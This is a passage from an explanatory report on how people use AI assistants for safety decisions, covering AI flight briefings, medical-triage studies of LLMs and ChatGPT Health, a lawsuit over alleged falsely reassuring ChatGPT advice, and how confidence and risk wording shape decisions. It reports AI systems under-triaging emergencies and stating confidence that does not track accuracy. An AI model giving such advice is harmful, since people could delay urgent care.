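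Survey answers are also a poor guide to how pilots behave. All 36 pilots refused the risk in the questionnaire, but every pilot with a chatbot in Arnold and colleagues' simulator took off with a failing engine. Those pilots had failed to notice the risk, and a cautious attitude offers little protection against a danger that pilots haven't recognised.

### AI briefings before a flight

Several products in 2026 are designed to help pilots notice dangers early enough to change their plans. In *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?*, an iPad Pilot News reviewer tried three of them on a planned flight from Ohio to Oshkosh, Wisconsin. PilotGPT summarised the weather, identified afternoon thunderstorms as the main danger and advised against leaving later in the day. WxBrief compared the forecast with the pilot's personal limits and suggested ways to reduce the risks, but left the decision to the pilot.

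The third product, PreFlightIQ, rated each of the flight's risks separately as green, yellow, red or unknown, so the pilot could see which ones needed attention. The "unknown" rating is valuable because it lets the program mark what it could not assess, which Stormwise's severity form did not allow.

One planned flight is too little evidence to judge how often any of these products misses a hazard. The iPad Pilot News reviewer found them useful for summarising information and suggesting questions, but recommended treating AI as an assistant, not an authority. A reader complained that PilotGPT gave him an "odd" altitude for a flight from Atlanta to Dallas. If he meant an odd number of thousands of feet, that would be a basic mistake, because westbound flights normally cruise at even thousands.

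Other tools simplify NOTAMs, the official coded notices that pilots have to read about hazards or changes, such as a closed runway. A long flight can involve a great many of them. According to AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*, the flight-planning company Jeppesen ForeFlight announced in July 2026 that its app would show a plain-language AI summary of each notice first. Pilots can open the original beside it. If no summary passes automated checks, the app shows only the original.

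These safeguards make errors easier to find, but a pilot has to open the original notice to find one that the checks missed, and a clear summary may give less reason to open it. Many pilots may not read the originals now, however. One reader of iPad Pilot News doubted that even 10 percent read every line of every notice, though that is only a guess. The right comparison is between pilots using summaries and pilots handling the coded notices as they do in practice. Neither the announcement nor the review includes this comparison.

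Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) has also previewed a connection that lets pilots use their ForeFlight data to ask ChatGPT about flight plans and refuelling stops. In the same announcement, its chief executive called general AI "confident, but often wrong" and promoted the company's aviation system as the remedy. He has a commercial interest in that comparison. For airlines, the company began in October with tools for crew scheduling and disruptions. AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* reports that human operators remain responsible for acting on the recommendations.

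Pilots should check the official forecast even when an AI briefing doesn't mention a thunderstorm, because the tool may have missed one. Checking takes little time and may prevent an accident.

### The pilot in command

The law leaves responsibility with the pilot even when a machine gives the instruction. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, nothing in the rules of the air relieves the pilot in command of the duty to take whatever action will best avoid a collision, including manoeuvres based on TCAS. This is consistent with the duty to obey an advisory, because obeying is normally the best action. A crew that ignores an advisory takes on more responsibility, and FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that it "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

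US federal regulation 14 CFR 91.103 requires the pilot in command to become familiar with all available information about a flight before it begins. For any flight away from the local airport, this includes weather reports and forecasts, fuel requirements, and alternatives if the pilot can't complete the flight as planned. For every flight, it includes runway lengths and the aircraft's take-off and landing distances. The regulation does not forbid using an AI summary to find or understand this information. But if a summary leaves out a closed runway, the original notice is still available information, so the pilot still has a duty to know about it.

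Pilots usually have time to meet this duty. Arnold and colleagues gave their pilots unlimited time to plan, with the G36's manual loaded on the planning device. The manual is 419 pages long, so an assistant could have helped by finding the right page, where the pilot could have read the flap setting before starting the engine.

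## What gets lost between user and assistant: evidence from medical triage

The chatbot in the flight simulator could not read the aircraft's instruments, so its advice depended on what the pilots told it. An assistant relies on the user's account in the same way when someone asks whether a bad headache can wait until morning. This is a question of medical *triage*, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Like a pilot's decision to turn back, triage is a judgement about safety, but doctors can agree in advance on the right answer for a written case. Researchers can then test how often people reach that answer with an assistant's help, without putting anyone in danger.

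### A randomized experiment with the public

In February 2026, Nature Medicine published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose among self-care at home, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

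The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
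|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one at the end | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, while people using them did so in about a third. The control group had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which would mean a success rate of about 47 percent if exactly a third of the LLM users succeeded. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing the right course of action. About 43 percent of those answers were right overall, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency of the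 case.

A patient's safety depends more on choosing the right course of action than on identifying the condition, since someone can go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. The models alone chose the right course only 56 percent of the time, so accuracy had less room to fall than it did for identifying conditions, where it fell from 95 percent to a third. For Llama 3, the gap between the model alone and its users was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is strong evidence that these LLMs did not help people decide where to go, but part of the reason is that the models were poor at deciding this themselves.

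Participants were also describing symptoms they had read about. People who have a terrible headache may describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened.

### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues traced the loss to two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their conversations with users, far less often than when they were given the whole scenario. Users then left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers. Even if every correct answer came from the model, only about half of the users who saw a relevant condition in the conversation named one.

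To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

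The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Others focused too much on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in the UK.

In the most dangerous example, two people described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told the first to seek emergency care, but told the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first user said that the headache had come on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency, but if that detail made the difference, the second user's omission and the model's error both contributed. A patient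 may not realise that the speed of onset matters, and GPT-4o did not make up for the omission.

Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 percent were right, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. Two users seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user, more usefully, held back a symptom to test whether the model's suggestion fitted it.

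Experts can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. So a lack of medical knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

### Tests without real users

Developers often assess medical models with exam questions or simulated patients, but neither predicted how real people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as the real users. The simulated results also varied much less and were only weakly related to how real people did on the same scenario.

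One likely reason is that an exam question has already selected the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first words and a well-described case the *preformulation gap*. Doctors close it by taking a history, asking the patient about symptoms and past illnesses. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. A model given a finished case skips this stage, where doctors do much of their diagnostic work.

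The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated it with members of the public and newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users will do better too.

Tests of newer models on written cases have given mixed results. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the NHS's online symptom checker on ten simulated patients. Both models recognised all five emergencies, while the symptom checker missed one. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Sense and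 Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians and found that even strong models failed to recommend needed care and changed their advice when the patient's wording varied in medically irrelevant ways. Brown's ten cases are too few to outweigh the failures in the other two studies, and none of the three measured what a patient would have done with the advice.

### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

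OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented patients, and ran each one 16 times, producing 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

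ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the least and most urgent ones. It told nearly two-thirds of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. It *under-triaged* 52 percent of the patients who needed the emergency department, meaning it recommended less urgent care than they needed.

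According to the study's supplement, the 52 percent figure comes from 64 responses about two illnesses, 33 of which under-triaged the patient. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. The team later tested four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across both sets, the under-triage rate was 17 percent. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses.

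The asthma responses are still worrying. In the version with measurements, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the carbon dioxide in their blood was slightly high. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote an explanation that called this "an early sign you're not ventilating as well" but added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Other responses described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. For ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health sometimes named the illness correctly but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A user who trusted these answers because they showed medical knowledge would have gone to hospital too late.

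Asking for a confidence score would not have helped the user much either. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79 percent when it was right and 76 percent when it was wrong. Among responses to the same vignette, its confidence did not predict whether the advice was correct.

Comments from family and friends affected the borderline cases, for which the doctors had accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. The recommendation shifted in 13 percent of responses with such a comment and in 3 percent of those without one. The practical effect may have been small, since only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline cases recommended less urgent care than the doctors would accept.

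The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message to patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. One of the study's senior researchers called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). "Erratic" is more accurate, because the message appeared in 17 percent of conversations about patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method and 24 percent of those about patients without a method, and all the messages in each group came from a single scenario.

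### Objections to the test

OpenAI disputed the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it while OpenAI improved its safety.

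The prompt did rule out such a conversation, because it instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions. One of the journal's reviewers raised the same problem and pointed out that 16 slightly different versions of a case are not 16 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that an open conversation might produce more qualified advice, but argued that real patients would probably get worse results because the vignettes gave the model complete and well-organised information.

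In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about format. They ran one version of each of the 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all newer than those in the experiment with the public. They varied whether the case used the original wording or a patient's everyday language, and whether the model answered with a letter or in prose. Two LLMs converted the prose answers into letters. The table shows the share of answers that under-triaged the four emergency vignettes on asthma and ketoacidosis.

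| | Letter | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

In the patient's wording, every prose answer marked as too low told the patient to see a doctor the same day, even though prose answers look much more dangerous than letter answers. In the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, which is typical, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scoring reduced this to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two such answers considered them appropriate and safe.

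The format can also distort results in the other direction. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in prose. An earlier version of their paper concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim after a fuller test, in which the models were slightly less accurate overall with patient-style wording and prose answers than with the original format.

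These results show that 52 percent is not a stable measure of how AI systems handle emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health, so the results don't show that it handles emergencies well. When the asthma vignette included measurements, the six newer models chose the emergency department every time in the original letter format. ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16 responses, and it had also failed on the exact version that the newer models passed, so the letter format can't explain the difference in that case.

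OpenAI's defence assumes that a conversation would have improved the advice, and it may have, since a model can ask for missing facts. But in the experiment with the public, participants could exchange as many messages as they liked, and the models still named a relevant condition less often than when they received the full case at once. In the rerun, 60% of the prose answers also gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report. Such advice can be medically sound and still fail if the patient misreads the meter or forgets what should prompt them to go to hospital.

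### The pulmonary embolism lawsuit

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him false reassurance over several weeks. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he consulted GPT-4o in 2025 about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that it advised him to stay in a recliner and said his condition would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes.

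In July 2025, Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the lungs' arteries. According to the complaint, doctors thought his long immobility had probably caused it. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* reports a further allegation that, on the morning of the emergency, ChatGPT told him his groin pain was not dangerous. Winters wants damages. He also wants ChatGPT Health suspended until it has undergone a safety evaluation, as Hamit (2026) reports in *Florida man sues OpenAI over ChatGPT medical advice*.

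OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. The case was newly filed when it was reported in July, and no court had decided whether the allegations were true or whether the advice caused the embolism. If the allegations are accurate, too little information may not have been the main problem, since according to the complaint Winters had shared laboratory results and scans and had discussed his health with ChatGPT for months. But the complaint contains only what one side selected from those conversations, and only the full record could show which symptoms he reported and when.

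### The model's accuracy and the user's

A model that is good at working out what symptoms mean is what Ned Hall calls an analyst expert, so it depends on the patient for the facts. Patients have most of the evidence about how they feel, but they may not know which parts matter. A patient can accept the model's judgement completely and still get bad advice, because the model judged a different set of symptoms from the ones they have.

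Suppose an assistant recommends the right level of care 90 percent of the time when it has all the relevant facts, and 50 percent when an important one is missing. If users leave out such a fact in 30 percent of conversations, the advice is right 78 percent of the time. If they also follow their own judgement instead in a random fifth of cases, and are right in 43 percent of those, their decisions are right 71 percent of the time.

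If users always deferred to the assistant, the 71 percent would rise to 78, but the 12 points lost to missing facts would remain lost. Halving the model's errors on complete cases would raise the accuracy of its advice to about 82 percent. Halving the number of conversations with a missing fact, perhaps by having the assistant ask better questions, would raise it to 84. A developer who reported only the 90 percent figure would be describing a result that few users experience.

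The most relevant track record is therefore how often people like the user make the right decision with the assistant's help. Without that record, users have good reason to rely less on the assistant when a missed emergency would do far more harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital. The Mount Sinai researchers advise people with chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state to seek medical care directly instead of relying only on a chatbot. They don't suggest that people stop using AI for health questions altogether.

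How much gets lost also depends on how much the user has to describe. Someone who asks whether a town has an official storm warning only needs to name the town, and software can look up the rest. A climber who asks whether to keep going has to mention the time, his pace, his remaining food and water, and how he feels. A beginner might describe the clouds in detail and never mention that it is already one in the afternoon.

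## How the wording of a risk changes what people do

An assistant with all the relevant facts and a good estimate still has to put that estimate into words. "A 5 percent chance of a storm", "storms are unlikely" and "you should be fine" could all describe the same forecast, but people may respond to them very differently. Psychologists have studied these responses for decades with weather forecasts, and more recently with LLMs. Their experiments rely on a few ways of scoring how good an estimate was.

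### Scoring a forecaster

A *reliability diagram* shows a forecaster's calibration. To draw one, a researcher groups past forecasts with similar stated probabilities and plots each group as a point, with its average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of times the event happened on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. If storms came on only 40 of 100 days with forecasts near 60 percent, that group's point would fall below the diagonal, because the forecaster overstated the risk.

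The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, sums up a forecaster's record in one number:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose an assistant gives these five forecasts:

| Day | Stated chance of a storm | Storm? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
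| Monday | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Wednesday | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Thursday | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Friday | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The average is 0.092. Someone who said 50 percent every day would have scored 0.25. Wednesday accounts for most of the assistant's error, and a forecast of 90 percent that day would have scored 0.81 instead of 0.36, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Five days are far too few for a reliability diagram.

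### Calibrated but useless

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the particular day it is forecasting. If storms come on 5 percent of days, an assistant that gives a 5 percent chance of storms every morning has a single point on its reliability diagram, and that point is on the diagonal.

If the assistant from the cost-loss example stated probabilities, it would give 30 percent on the 135 days out of 1,000 when it warned and 1.2 percent on the rest. It too would be perfectly calibrated. With the first assistant, the local hiker would cancel every trip. The second is more useful to her because its forecasts distinguish riskier days from safer ones.

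The Brier scores are 0.048 for the first assistant and 0.038 for the second. Both look much better than the 0.092 in the table only because storms are rare. Even an assistant that always said "no chance of a storm" would score 0.05. A developer who reports a low Brier score for a rare danger should therefore also report the score from always forecasting the base rate.

### What "a 30 percent chance of rain" means to people

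Even a well-calibrated number can mislead if people misunderstand what it refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what the forecast in the title meant. The choices were rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. Europeans most often chose "30 percent of the time", and people in every European city most often picked the meteorologists' meaning as the least appropriate. Several people instead thought the forecast meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

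If a chance of rain meant rain in part of the region or for part of the day, it would certainly rain somewhere at some time, but the correct reading allows for a completely dry day. A hiker who takes "a 30 percent chance of thunderstorms" to mean storms for 30 percent of the day might plan to sit out a short storm. If she takes it to mean storms over 30 percent of the area, she might pick another ridge.

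Still, the misunderstanding hardly changed what people said they would do about ordinary rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what probability of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56 percent among people who read the forecast correctly, 54 percent among those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51 percent among those who thought it referred to area. The misunderstanding may matter more when the right response depends on where and when the danger comes, as it does with lightning.

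Official explanations sometimes made the confusion worse. The Dutch weather service's website described a 10 to 30 percent chance of rain as both "almost none" and "almost nowhere", which mixed up probability with area. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the *reference class*, the set of cases the percentage refers to. A forecaster giving a 30 percent chance of rain could say that when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. Gigerenzer and colleagues did not test whether this wording helps.

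The same ambiguity affects medical risks. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five in ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters.

Single numbers leave out uncertainty. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), Susan Joslyn, a psychologist who studies forecasts, points out that "the high temperature will be 53 degrees" sounds certain, although forecasters may expect anything from 49 to 56.

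### Words in place of numbers

Words such as "unlikely" avoid confusion about what a percentage refers to, but people attach very different probabilities to them. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility." When Sherman Kent, who led the group, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

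A word can have a published definition and still be too vague to act on. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, uses "unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 33 percent. The local hiker should go if the chance of a storm is 1 percent and cancel if it is 5 percent. The visitor, whose threshold is 8 percent, should go in both cases but cancel at 30 percent. "Storms are unlikely" would be accurate on all three days, so neither of them could use it to decide whether to go.

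Even researchers are inconsistent when they translate numbers into words. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that some studies have treated 75 percent confidence as high and others as medium.

### Numbers in the road-salting game

Stating a risk in numbers is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions, and Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) concluded in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* that it does. The evidence comes from a road-salting game like the one in the research on false alarms. LeClerc (2014) describes one such experiment in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

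The players were 304 people from introductory psychology courses. Each decided whether to salt a town's roads on 120 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night. A player who didn't salt paid nothing if the night stayed above freezing but lost $6,000 if it froze. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17 percent. Players who finished with enough virtual money received a few real dollars.

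Every player saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw the probability of freezing, such as 20 percent. Others saw that risk as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this", or saw a recommendation from a computer program. The middle columns of the table show how much more players lost per night than they would have with the best possible choices, and how much they trusted the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns cover nights with a 10 to 23 percent chance of freezing, when the choice was close.

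| Forecast | Extra loss | Trust | Salted needlessly | Failed to salt when it was worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| With a recommendation | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| With a probability | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| With a frequency | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Players who saw a probability or a frequency made better decisions overall than those who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. LeClerc found no significant difference between the probability and frequency formats. The recommendation was always the best choice given the odds, so anyone who followed it every night would have had no extra loss. But it didn't significantly improve decisions, so the players who saw it must often have ignored it.

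Probabilities and frequencies also helped people cope with bad forecasts. When LeClerc doubled the average error, everyone did worse, but the decline was smaller for players given either one. He suggests that a forecast of 35 degrees looks wrong when the night freezes, while a 20 percent chance of freezing allows for that outcome.

These results come from the about 150 players who began with the more accurate forecasts. Among players who began with the poor forecasts, the type of forecast made no significant difference to decisions or trust. A user whose first experiences with an assistant are bad may therefore gain little from its numbers later, however much they improve.

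The last column of the table matters most for safety. On nights when the risk was only just high enough to justify salting, players who saw a probability were more likely to leave the roads unsalted than players who saw none. They wasted less salt, but they seem to have treated a risk of about 20 percent as small. Those who described a cut-off in percentages put it at 31 percent on average, when the correct figure was 17. Of the 155 players who saw either kind of number, only two said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty.

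Giving people a number can therefore improve their decisions on average and still leave them too relaxed about a low probability of serious harm. This problem could be worse on a mountain, where the local hiker should cancel when the risk is as low as 2 percent. That is a reason to give a recommendation along with the number. In Bolton and Katok's game, giving both captured most of the benefits of each.

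### What readers infer from a chatbot's prose

Users usually see only a chatbot's finished prose, not the probability it assigns to its answer being right. An LLM writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, and researchers can use these figures to measure how strongly it favours one answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could judge from the prose whether an answer was right.

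The participants read answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2 to exam or trivia questions, along with the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions of widely varying difficulty, and the models answered only 50 to 63 percent of them correctly.

The study scored these estimates in two ways. One was *expected calibration error*, the average distance between the points on a reliability diagram and its diagonal, with larger groups counting for more. People's estimates had much larger errors than the models' internal probabilities, and on the exam questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

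The other measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and so would the assistant that says "5 percent" every morning. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the models' explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

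In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave the highest ratings to answers that began "I am sure", followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a statement of confidence. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference.

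Matching an assistant's opening phrases to its internal confidence might help people judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the existing ratings for answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In this selected data, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong. The method required access to the model's internal probabilities.

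A model told to express doubt can also give bad reasons for it. One exam question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A hiker could easily reject good advice because of an invented objection like this.

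### Labels of high and low confidence

Fregosi and colleagues tested how people respond when a confidence label is right or wrong. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, and half were correct.

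In eight puzzles, the suggested answer was shown with high confidence if it was right and low confidence if it was wrong. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw these suggestions. In another seven puzzles, wrong suggestions had high confidence and right ones had low confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The suggestions in the other five puzzles had medium confidence.

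Participants tended to believe the confidence labels. The researchers used an index to measure how often people whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice, with values above 1 meaning that they rejected it more often than they accepted it. The index was about 6 when the correct advice was labelled low-confidence and about 0.5 when it was labelled high-confidence. Wrong advice labelled high-confidence also misled more of the people whose first answer was right, although most of them kept that answer.

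The 20-point gain probably overstates how much good labels would help in practice. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated when it fits that particular answer, so answers with a calibrated "high" label were always right and those with a calibrated "low" label were always wrong. No real system can label answers this way without already knowing which are right, and even a well-calibrated assistant is sometimes confident and wrong. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading labels may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

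Participants rated the confident advice more useful than the low-confidence advice, at 2.5 out of 4 against 1.9. The label's accuracy made much less difference to their ratings, at 2.2 against 2.1. A developer who relied on user ratings might therefore make an assistant sound more confident without making it more accurate.

### Do models know when they are wrong?

A model's internal probabilities can be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the confidence it puts into words is often less accurate, according to research cited by Steyvers and colleagues. However, another study they cite obtained well-calibrated statements of confidence for short factual answers with the right prompts. In the Mount Sinai test of triage, ChatGPT Health stated nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

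*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), an independent researcher's review of work up to March 2026, describes similar problems elsewhere. In one study of fact-checking in several languages, smaller models expressed more confidence than larger ones but were less accurate. In another study, leading models often failed to recognise that a medical question had no answer. The review doesn't cover newer models, and a result on medical questions may not hold for weather.

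Koch also describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and the effect lasted after they stopped using the system. If this happens outside the laboratory, a hiker who planned with an assistant that sounded confident could still be too sure of himself on the mountain, when he is no longer using it.

Having another LLM check the answer may not solve the problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Fluent explanations did not make the models more accurate judges, and made them worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data. The models stood in for human readers, so the result is weak evidence about people, but it is more relevant to a developer who plans to have one model approve another's answers.

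### When doubt helps and when it doesn't

Expressions of doubt help users if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and says "I'm not sure" on 20 of the 100. A beginner relies on his own judgement for those 20, where he is right 60 percent of the time, and accepts the rest of the assistant's answers.

If 12 of the 20 doubtful answers are wrong, he gets 84 correct answers, which is better than the assistant. If the assistant expresses doubt at random, only 4 of the 20 are wrong, and he gets 76. He relies less on the assistant in both cases, but in the second, most of the advice he rejects is correct. If the assistant expressed doubt about everything, he would get 60 correct answers by taking the doubt seriously and 80 by ignoring it.

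What the beginner does instead of following a doubtful answer matters as much as which answers are marked as doubtful. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rejected the model's answer to an exam question were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. If the beginner took the 20 doubtful answers to a ranger who was always right, he would score 92 in the first case and 84 in the second. Even badly placed doubt does little harm if the user has time to check a better source.

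Expressing uncertainty does the most harm when it weakens a correct warning. The players who ignored a 20 percent chance of freezing had no reason to think the figure was wrong, and they still took the risk. A climber who wants to reach the summit may hear "I'm not certain, but lightning is possible by two" as permission to continue. The assistant may be sure that he should turn back even though it is uncertain whether lightning will come.

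It is also easy to misread a risk given as the chance that nothing will happen, as with the trip that was "95 percent safe". Stating the probability of harm directly, as a 5 percent chance, makes the danger easier to see.

All of this assumes that the assistant expresses doubt when it should. In the replay of weather alerts, the model did not mention the missing alert data in most of its replies, even when instructed to.

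### Emergency alerts written with AI

Emergency managers, the officials who lead the local response to disasters, have to describe risks to thousands of people at once. In October 2026, the news outlet Grist reported that many do this badly, using jargon, leaving out facts they assume everyone knows, and adding details that distract from what people need to do. Many send alerts so rarely that they have forgotten their training by the time they need it.

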